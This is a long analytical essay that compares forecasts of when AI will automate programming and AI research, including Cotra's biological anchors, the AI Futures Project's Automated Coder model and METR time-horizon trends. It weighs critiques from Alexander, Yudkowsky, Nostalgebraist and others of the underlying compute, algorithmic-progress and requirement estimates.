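In December 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published a model that turns METR's measurements into a forecast. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system that can replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. The group later described it as the point at which the company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for their work, which is Cotra's parity applied only to coding.

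Like Cotra's and Davidson's models, the AI Futures model forecasts when a developer will have enough effective compute. To estimate this threshold, the forecaster extends the trend in time horizons to a task length at which AI should be able to replace the developer's programmers, and works out the effective compute at that point. The model then projects how fast the developer will reach the threshold, given its chips, its staff and the help it already gets from AI.

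The forecaster has to choose the required task length. Kokotajlo first chose a horizon of three years at 80% success, but wondered whether one month might be enough or 100 years might be needed. A simple calculation shows how much the choice matters. It starts from Mythos Preview's three hours in May 2026 and uses 2,000 working hours per year and a constant doubling time.

| Required 80% time horizon | Date if it doubles every 4 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
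|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Spring 2028 | Late 2029 |
| 1 year | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |
| 3 years | End of 2029 | Late 2032 |
| 100 years | Late 2031 | Late 2035 |

Raising the required task length from one month to 100 years multiplies it by 1,200 but delays the date by only about three and a half years at the faster doubling time. Using the slower doubling time for a three-year task length delays the date by almost as much.

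The full model assumes that doubling times will get shorter. Its builders argue that an AI system will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite, and a horizon that doubles at a constant pace never becomes infinite. With Kokotajlo's original settings, a constant pace would have moved the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 with a doubling time of about four months.

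Research takes more than coding, so the model also tracks "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions, design experiments and learn from the results. After the Automated Coder arrives, experiments go faster, but the supply of compute still limits how many the company can run. The company no longer needs human researchers once the AI's research taste matches that of the best of them.

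The new model gave later dates than the one the group had published in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. With Lifland's settings, the median for a similar coding milestone was about five years later. About two of those years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding, partly because the old model didn't account for improvements getting harder to find. Another two came from slower projected growth in compute and staff and from including the compute that experiments need. New estimates of the inputs, mostly related to time horizons, added about one year.

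### The revisions of April and August 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It also moved their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks earlier by about a year and a half.

The main reason was METR's data. The AI Futures Project switched to a newer version of METR's test and added several recent models, including Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo then shortened his assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Opus 4.6 to cut the required horizon from three years to one. The project lists no such change for Lifland, whose date moved at least as far, so the faster trend probably mattered more than the shorter requirement.

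In August 2026 the group moved its dates only slightly earlier but changed its method more. The forecasters now saw serious weaknesses in relying on time horizons. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree widely about whether the doubling time will keep getting shorter. The group therefore added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' programmers.

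It now gives coding uplift the most weight. In a simplified version, the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift is 2, that the part above 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

The starting value is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4 in April 2026, while a METR study of programmers found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would move the date in the simplified version to about April 2030.

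Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, revenue and uplift gave him almost the same date, and became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the inputs for all three himself. The group tried not to look at the results first, but acknowledged that it might have unconsciously favoured its existing views. Since August its forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out delays from regulation or from companies choosing to slow down.

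### What each method has to assume

Cotra's original method relies on a link between the computation in a brain and the compute needed to train a model. Kokotajlo had come to doubt that link, and a commenter on the 2023 conversation argued that the brain gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the compute needed for transformative AI.

Cotra replied that, of all past approaches, forecasting from compute had come closest to predicting when AI would become interesting, and she mentioned the roboticist Hans Moravec. Erdil was less impressed. He said, relying on second-hand knowledge, that Moravec had apparently predicted in 1988 that AI would match the brain by about 2010. If that happened in 2037 instead, it would have taken 49 years rather than 22, more than twice as long as Moravec predicted.

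Her reply is good evidence that compute matters, and the AI Futures model still relies on compute. It is much weaker evidence for any particular conversion from brains to training runs, since Cotra's own anchors differ by many orders of magnitude. But the brain could provide at least a rough scale in 2020, when AI systems could do almost none of the long tasks METR might have timed.

A forecast based on time horizons has to assume that the trend will continue and that AI can automate research once its time horizon reaches a certain length. *METR Time Horizons* argues that at least one of these must be true: AI will master the tests without becoming AGI, the recent doubling time of about 3.5 months is temporary, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s.

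Greenblatt's forecasts show how AI could have a very long time horizon on one kind of work for two years and still be unable to fully automate AI research. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he expects AI to reach a 50% time horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Yet he gives slightly less than a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

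Cotra's point about dividing up projects answers part of this objection. If long research projects consist of shorter tasks, AI may not need to handle a year of work as a single task. But someone still has to decide which tasks are worth doing. The AI Futures model deals with this by forecasting research taste separately, but research taste is harder to measure than coding ability.

The second possibility, a slower trend, is easier to include. Companies have improved their models largely by buying more chips, and *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that this rapid expansion can last only a few more years. The AI Futures model extends time horizons along effective compute rather than the calendar, so slower growth in compute automatically delays its dates. Kokotajlo had argued in 2023 that forecasters should not stretch a trend just because plans usually take longer than people expect, since nobody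 halves the slope of Moore's law for that reason. That argument is reasonable as long as whatever drives the trend keeps growing. But Cotra said in 2023 that easy increases in spending would run out within a few years, so a forecaster who expects the Automated Coder in the 2030s cannot simply extend the four-month doubling time.

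## Why the versions disagree

Forecasters who reason from effective compute have published medians from 2028 to about 2090. The table gives the main ones by date.

| Author | Date | Event forecast | What changed | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model | 2020 | Somebody can afford to train TAI | Original version | About 2052 |
| Cotra, personal view | 2020 | TAI arrives | Considerations outside the model | About 2050 |
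| Cotra, personal view | August 2022 | TAI arrives, with automated AI research as the bar | Easier target, shorter horizons, cheaper compute | 2040 |
| Hobbhahn, best guess | 2022 | Somebody can afford to train TAI | Smaller model, faster algorithms | 2036 |
| Hobbhahn, independent impression | 2022 | Somebody can afford to train TAI | Allowance for disruption and surprises | 2041 |
| Davidson | 2023 | AI can readily do all cognitive tasks | AI speeds up AI research | 2043 |
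| Forecasting Research Institute | July 2023 | Somebody can afford to train TAI | Superforecasters' inputs | About 2090 |
| Cotra, in conversation | 2023 | AI can replace 99% of fully remote jobs | Short horizon training as the default | About 2036 |
| Hobbhahn, later note | December 2023 | AGI | Personal judgement, no new run | 2030 or earlier |
| Crox | 2025 | Full economic automation | Newer growth rates, lower requirement | About 2030 (mean of scenarios) |
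| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | AI can replace a leading company's programmers | Task lengths instead of the brain | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Cotra | 2026 | AI contributes more to AI research than people do | Task lengths and judgement | About 2030 (best guess) |

Cotra's own model, Hobbhahn's 2022 versions and the Forecasting Research Institute's re-run all estimate when the same event will happen. Their medians range from 2036 to about 2090, so most of the spread would remain even if every version used the same definition of transformative AI.

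The other dates are for different milestones. Davidson's 2043 is for a higher level of ability than TAI requires. Cotra's 2040, given in 2022, is for AI that automates AI research, which would come before the tenfold faster growth she had in mind in 2020. The AI Futures Project's milestone covers only programming, so Kokotajlo's 2028 is not directly comparable with Cotra's 2040. But even when Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil gave dates for the same event in 2023, the replacement of remote workers, their medians were 36 years apart.

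### How fast effective compute grows

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten argues that the 2020 forecast gave a late date because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress, and that she got nearly everything else right. She and Davidson assumed that better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's data show a factor of about 3. Physical compute grew about 3.6-fold a year, partly because companies trained models for longer, which Cotra and Davidson had left out. Together, the two rates make effective compute grow about 10.7-fold a year.

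A simple example shows how much this matters. At a constant yearly growth factor g, closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes

12 / log₁₀ g years

Alexander's figure of twelve orders of magnitude is close to the gap between the roughly 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3 and the medium horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date, starting in 2020 |
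|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| 5.8-fold (2.5-fold, with algorithmic progress raised from 1.3 to 3) | 16 | 2036 |
| 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected total growth of 3.6-fold a year. This looks like a slip, since 3.6 is also his figure for the observed growth of physical compute alone. Crox, whose update he draws on, gives 2.5 for Davidson's interactive model, and the model's settings support that figure. In those settings, the share of world output spent on chips grows by 19% a year, the share of chips used for training by 55% and the economy by 3%, so physical compute grows about 1.9-fold. Better algorithms add a factor of about 1.24, which brings the total to nearly 2.4, and slightly cheaper hardware accounts for the rest. Cotra's long-run inputs give 2.2 to 2.5. The old forecasts were therefore further from the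 observed rate than Alexander says, which strengthens his argument.

The comparison of growth rates also leaves out Cotra's accurate forecast of compute in 2025. Her model has a developer spending $1 billion that year on about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 4,000 times as much as GPT-3 took. This implies more than fivefold growth a year from 2020 to 2025, followed by a much slower rise. Alexander told a reader on Astral Codex Ten that her figure for the largest model of 2025 was almost exactly right. Her error in physical compute therefore concerns the years after 2025, whereas her error in algorithmic progress began to accumulate in 2020. Algorithmic efficiency grew 3-fold a year instead of the 1.3-fold she assumed, which over five years put effective compute about 65 times higher than she expected.

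### Whether one corrected input is enough

Alexander claims that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current ones. In the example above, this correction moves the date from 2050 to 2036, but unlike Cotra's model, the example assumes that algorithms improve forever.

In the simplified version of her spreadsheet, if algorithms improve threefold a year, they reach their cap in 2031 and the medium horizon median becomes affordable in 2045, the same year as with her own inputs. Without the cap, it becomes affordable in 2036, after algorithms have improved about 177,000-fold since 2025.

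Faster growth in spending would not have moved the median much earlier either. Even if algorithmic gains reached their cap immediately and a developer would already pay about $400 billion, roughly Cotra's ceiling for the mid-2040s, the training run would still need 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. A dollar would therefore have to buy 7.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which at her starting price and halving time happens in about 2044. Her median was late because of the limits on algorithms and spending together with the price of compute, so changing only the rate of algorithmic progress would have left it nearly the same.

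Alexander supports his claim by citing Crox's work with Davidson's model, which he describes as a recalculation with Epoch AI's numbers that gives 2030. But Crox also reduced the training requirement, and with faster growth alone the model gave late 2034.

Even so, the 2020 forecast's caps on total algorithmic progress now look too low. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, the total gain passed the short horizon anchor's cap of a hundredfold in 2024 and reached the medium horizon anchor's cap of a thousandfold in about 2026. Cotra meant the caps to apply to a transformative model, so gains on smaller models do not strictly contradict them, but nothing in the measured trend suggests a limit at those values. Alexander's diagnosis is better if "algorithmic progress" means both the yearly rate and the cap.

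Whether gains will continue depends on what researchers are trying to do. Alexander attributes Cotra's low rate of improvement to her reliance on the AlexNet measurement. He argues that researchers had already found most of the improvements for such an easy task, while the hardest tasks still offered many. A reader asked whether the hard tasks would also run out of easy improvements. Alexander replied that the compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability should fall ever more slowly, but that this need not slow progress at the frontier, where the level keeps rising. Cotra's model uses a fixed level, the training of one transformative model, so his answer leaves room for some cap on the gains.

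### Current estimates of algorithmic progress and training costs

The estimates of algorithmic progress still differ widely. The last column shows how long each rate takes to produce a thousandfold gain.

| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 inputs | 1.2 to 1.4 | 20 to 35 |
| Gains that Gundlach and colleagues traced to particular innovations, 2012–2023 | Less than 1.5 | More than 16 |
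| Superforecasters' median | 1.5 | 16 |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.7 | 13 |
| Total gain that Gundlach and colleagues cite, 2012–2023 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Epoch AI | 3 | 6 |

Epoch AI's figure comes from its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, which attributes the threefold yearly fall in development cost to new training techniques and better data. Part of the spread therefore depends on what counts as an algorithm. Crox also notes that transformers outperform older networks at today's scale but do worse at small scales, so a test on small models understates the gain. But some adjustments work only for one family of models and stop helping with the next generation. He used 1.5-fold progress in his conservative scenario for this kind of reason, and thought that training models to reason might raise the rate to something like tenfold.

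If Cotra had used Hernandez and Brown's figure of 1.7 unchanged, she would have closed about a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3, measured in orders of magnitude. The other roughly two-thirds came from the evidence she relied on. Alexander thinks this is a good excuse because she had almost nothing else to go on. However, Hernandez and Brown had also found faster progress for some transformers and game-playing systems. Cotra wrote at the time that she had spent less effort on this input than on any other main component of the model, and that she expected many readers to change it.

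The forecasts of what the largest training runs would cost in the mid-2020s can now be roughly checked. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train in early 2025. That is two fifths of the $1 billion Cotra expected for that year, and more than ten times what the superforecasters expected for the end of 2024. If spending then grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate Crox uses, the largest run would have reached $1 billion in early 2026, a year later than Cotra expected.

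Developers pay for more than the final training run. Crox expected the data centres for a leading model of 2027 to cost about $10 billion to build, but later thought that figure too low. New models also do not always take more compute to train than the ones before them. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than GPT-4 but less than GPT-4.5.

The growth example's date of 2032 depends on the recent pace continuing for years. At that pace, the cost of a training run would rise from $400 million in early 2025 to about $240 billion in early 2032. Physical compute would reach about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Crox thought that energy supply could begin to limit training at around 10²⁹ FLOP, and chip production and data at around 10³⁰.

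Two kinds of measurement would settle most of this dispute. Researchers could train old and new designs at several sizes and compare how much compute each needs for the same result, which would separate general gains from those that appear only at large scale. They could also track how much compute one fixed, demanding ability requires over several years. If that amount is still falling threefold a year after a total reduction of ten thousandfold, Cotra's caps are wrong for practical purposes. If it levels off, she was mainly wrong about the rate, and the remaining progress depends on money and hardware.

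### Whether the compute requirement was right

Alexander thinks Cotra's estimate of the compute requirement held up well. He argues that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so the forecast hardly changes if one keeps only the most plausible one, the medium horizon anchor, which assumes a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. He is right about the median, because Cotra put 35% of the weight below that anchor and 35% above it. But the extremes cancel only because she chose those weights, and Hobbhahn's aggressive version puts more than half the weight below the medium horizon anchor.

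The short and long horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart. That is more than half of the full twelve, though he also thinks the choice of horizon matters little across that range. The gap takes about 18 years to cross at 2.5-fold annual growth and about seven at 10.7-fold, so people who still disagree about the requirement now disagree less about the date.

A critic who replied to Alexander in 2026 rejected cancelling as a defence. The critic imagines an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5%, but whose range runs from the end of all work at the return of Christ to a boom caused by helpful aliens. Anybody who saw those extremes would doubt the number in the middle, even though they may cancel. The critic considers the evolution anchor a similar warning sign in Cotra's forecast. Tiny worms called nematodes account for over 90% of the anchor's computation, and the critic sees no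 connection between what happened in a worm's nervous system and how much computation it takes to design a mind.

Behind this is an argument about when rough estimates work. If an estimate multiplies five quantities and each guess is wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction, the result will typically be wrong by

2^√5 ≈ 4.7

If one of the numbers multiplied together is a million times too high or too low, so is the product, unless another error offsets it. Averaging several estimates helps when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing. Cotra's anchors are rival hypotheses, most of which must be wrong, so averaging them produces a sensible answer only if at least one is close to the truth. The critic is right about this, although the evolution anchor is a poor example because removing it hardly changes the median. The more important doubt is about the comparison with the human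 brain, which four of the six anchors use in some form to set a model's size or speed.

The estimate of the brain's speed assumes about 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing about once a second, with roughly one FLOP per firing, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. David Schneider-Joseph, commenting on Alexander's retrospective, pointed out that Cotra estimated how much less efficient an artificial system would be largely by comparing other technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given about the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they provide almost no information about the algorithms of 2020. Alexander repeated the point in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* and asked whether everybody had missed it.

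If the comparison gives the same answer in any year, the choice of year is arbitrary. If Cotra had made it in 2000 and assumed that the requirement halves every two years, as she did for the medium horizon anchor, the requirement would have fallen by a factor of about a thousand by 2020. At her growth rates, the forecast date would then be nearly eight years earlier. This objection applies only to how fast a transformative model must run. Cotra took the ratio of computation to parameters and the growth of data needs from actual neural networks, so those parts of the requirement do reflect the technology of 2020.

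Alexander also concludes from METR's results that a horizon anchor of seconds is too short. AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and by early 2026 they were completing tasks that take people several hours, but they were still not AGI. He thinks a horizon of years is unnecessary, because many employees leave an AI company within a year and a succession of them can still do valuable work. A reader objected that departing employees leave papers and experience for their successors, whereas a language model forgets whatever is outside its context window. Others answered that AI agents can leave notes too, often better ones than people do.

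The inference fails because METR's horizon and Cotra's measure different things. Her short horizon anchor predicts that about 10³¹ FLOP would be enough to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, so a smaller model's failure to transform the economy does not contradict it. If a system trained mostly on short tasks can complete long ones, that counts in favour of the anchor.

Larger training runs will soon provide a better test of the anchors. Crox estimated the effective compute of the best systems of late 2024 at about 10²⁷ FLOP measured against 2022 algorithms, or roughly 10²⁸ measured against 2020 algorithms. At twelvefold growth a year, the largest training run would have passed the GPT-N anchor's median in early 2026. It would pass the short horizon median in late 2027 and the medium horizon median around the end of 2030. Crox inferred the size of some models from their prices,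 so these dates may be off by a year or more. If AI is still far from transformative well after effective compute passes 10³¹ FLOP, the short horizon anchor will have lost much of its support. If AI becomes transformative before effective compute reaches that level, Cotra's median requirement was more than three orders of magnitude too high.

The critic also doubts this test's assumption that training compute matters most. According to the critic, each earlier GPT model took about a hundred times as much compute to train as its predecessor, but GPT-5 took less than ten times as much as GPT-4. AI kept improving because developers let models spend more computation on each answer. The critic sees this as the kind of change Yudkowsky expected to upset the forecast. Alexander sees it as a visible bend in the trend of METR's time horizons, but one too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude.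 A commenter agreed with him that it had provided about two years of progress almost for free, but expected the cost of running such models to overtake the cost of hiring people. Davidson had estimated that longer thinking could reduce the training requirement by one to three orders of magnitude. At the rate Cotra expected, that equals two and a half to seven and a half years of growth, so the reduction is not negligible, but the requirement is still meaningful.

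Data may be a larger gap in the forecast. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows which datasets and training environments would produce general intelligence, and that a forecast of compute cannot make up for this. Karnofsky called this one of the most compelling objections to the method, and stronger than the points Yudkowsky had concentrated on. Kokotajlo was less worried, because a company that spends $10 billion on a training run could spend another $1 billion on 2,000 professionals, paid $100,000 a year for five years, to prepare data and build environments. The commenter replied that companies can easily buy data only for tasks they already know how to describe and score. Comparing progress on such tasks with progress on work that nobody can check automatically would show who is right. If AI systems continue to master software far faster than research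 judgement as compute grows, the forecast's compute requirement leaves out something necessary.

### Whether the method can produce any date

Yudkowsky rejects the method whatever its inputs. He argues that evolution and human engineers find intelligence in such different ways that the computation evolution used is a poor guide to how much engineers will need. He also invokes Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was thirty years away, and he suspects that her model had enough loosely constrained inputs to produce whatever date seemed reasonable.

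Karnofsky replied that past forecasts do not follow Platt's law closely. A commenter then fitted a line to them. The match was poor, but it became tolerable when the commenter excluded forecasts of dates beyond 2100. The median of the remaining forecasts was 25 years ahead. The later versions of Cotra's forecast do not follow the law at all. Her median was 18 years away in 2022 and about 13 in 2023, and her 2026 guess for parity in AI research is about four years away. This removes the suspicion about thirty years in particular, but the inputs could still have followed changing opinion just as well as changing evidence.

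Yudkowsky's dates have held up better than his account of how AI would get there. As Alexander reconstructs the argument, either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find something better during the decades in which it failed to, and both possibilities lead to dates before 2050. But Yudkowsky also suspected that the GPT design would level off not far beyond GPT-3, even if scaled up to the size Cotra had calculated. Alexander sees no new paradigm so far, and thinks Cotra was mostly right to expect smooth progress. Yudkowsky's supporters can answer that developers added reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as well as scaling up the old design.

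In 2026, Yudkowsky argued with Kokotajlo about what the spreadsheet had contributed. Kokotajlo recalled that he had replaced each of Cotra's inputs with the value he found most plausible and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why users of the method do not admit that their intuition comes first if the method gives 2030 or 2050 equally well. Kokotajlo answered that using the model had changed his intuition, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. A reader on Astral Codex Ten also reported moving from about 2050 to about 2030 after entering different values.

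These accounts are good evidence that the model can change somebody's mind, but weaker evidence that it changes minds in the right direction, because the superforecasters' inputs give about 2090 in the same spreadsheet. Kokotajlo had once compared Cotra's framework to a climate model and recommended that everybody derive their timelines from some version of it. He argued that even somebody who thinks data are the real obstacle can use it by giving more weight to very high compute requirements. Because it can accommodate such different views, the framework is useful for locating a disagreement but rules out very little by itself.

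Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argues that the model mostly restates the assumption that Moore's law will continue. If compute keeps getting cheaper for long enough, somebody can eventually afford any amount of it, even enough to repeat evolution. Alexander replies that every forecast depends on background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date. He also expects AGI to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so the breakdown would not matter much.

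On Cotra's 2020 inputs, however, Nostalgebraist's argument is stronger than Alexander's. Without cheaper hardware, the medium horizon training run would still be about 700 times too expensive in 2045, when algorithmic gains and spending have both reached their limits. Spending would then grow only with the economy, at 3% a year, and would take more than two centuries to make up the difference. Alexander's reply holds for forecasts that drop the cap on algorithms, where hardware contributes a smaller share of the progress. The model also depends on growth in the compute a dollar buys, and that assumption has held so far. Crox uses an Epoch AI estimate that this quantity grows by about 35% a year, which doubles it every 2.3 years, compared with the 2.5 years Cotra assumed.

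Nostalgebraist mentioned the weak basis of the algorithmic forecast almost in passing, but Alexander thinks this turned out to be the important point. A formal analysis of how each input affects the result might have made it more prominent. Replacing fixed rates with distributions, as Hobbhahn recommended, would have helped only if the distributions had included both a threefold yearly gain and a much higher cap.

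Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends the method while accepting most of the specific criticisms he has heard. He argues that if a crude, expensive route to TAI becomes affordable in some year, somebody will probably have found that route or a cheaper one by then, so the calculation gives a soft upper bound on the date. Cotra made a similar argument but also saw reasons TAI might arrive later, so she treated the model's output as a rough central estimate.

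Readers of Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky disputed whether an upper bound based on the compute needed for brute-force evolution is informative. One defender proposed spreading probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between today's compute and the bound. Each order of magnitude would get 5% if the bound is 20 away and 2.5% if it is 40 away, so halving the distance doubles the estimated chance that the next tenfold increase in compute will be enough. The objector replied that the bound applies only to brute-force evolution. Neural networks might stop improving long before they reach that scale, and the bound can't be used to tell whether they will. The even spread is reasonable for somebody who knows nothing else, but how neural networks have responded to more compute is better evidence than the bound.

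The case that better inputs vindicate the method also relies on agreement with other forecasts, which is limited evidence. Alexander judges the corrected model a success because its forecast of about 2030 matches current expectations. One reader pointed out that 2043, Davidson's forecast, has not arrived yet, and Alexander agreed that calling that forecast wrong was a judgement call. Many forecasts also draw on the same earlier work. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE both determine the training requirement by Cotra's method.

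Some critics would prefer that forecasters publish no number when reasonable assumptions give very different answers. One of them once had to estimate the future market for carbon fibre in cars, got answers more than a thousandfold apart, and wrote about possible scenarios instead. Cotra's compute requirement spans 22 orders of magnitude, so the comparison is fair to the half of her model that estimates it. The half that projects physical compute has done much better, and readers could not have checked it if she had published only scenarios.

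The spreadsheet can produce almost any year with suitable inputs, so the year TAI arrives will not settle the dispute over the method. A fairer test would give forecasters who disagree about the date the same measurements of spending, hardware and algorithmic progress, and have them write down in advance how each new measurement should change their result. If their dates converged as the data came in, the framework would be as useful as its defenders claim. If each forecaster instead adjusted the compute requirement or the caps to keep their original date, Yudkowsky would be right that forecasters' intuitions about the date come before the calculation.
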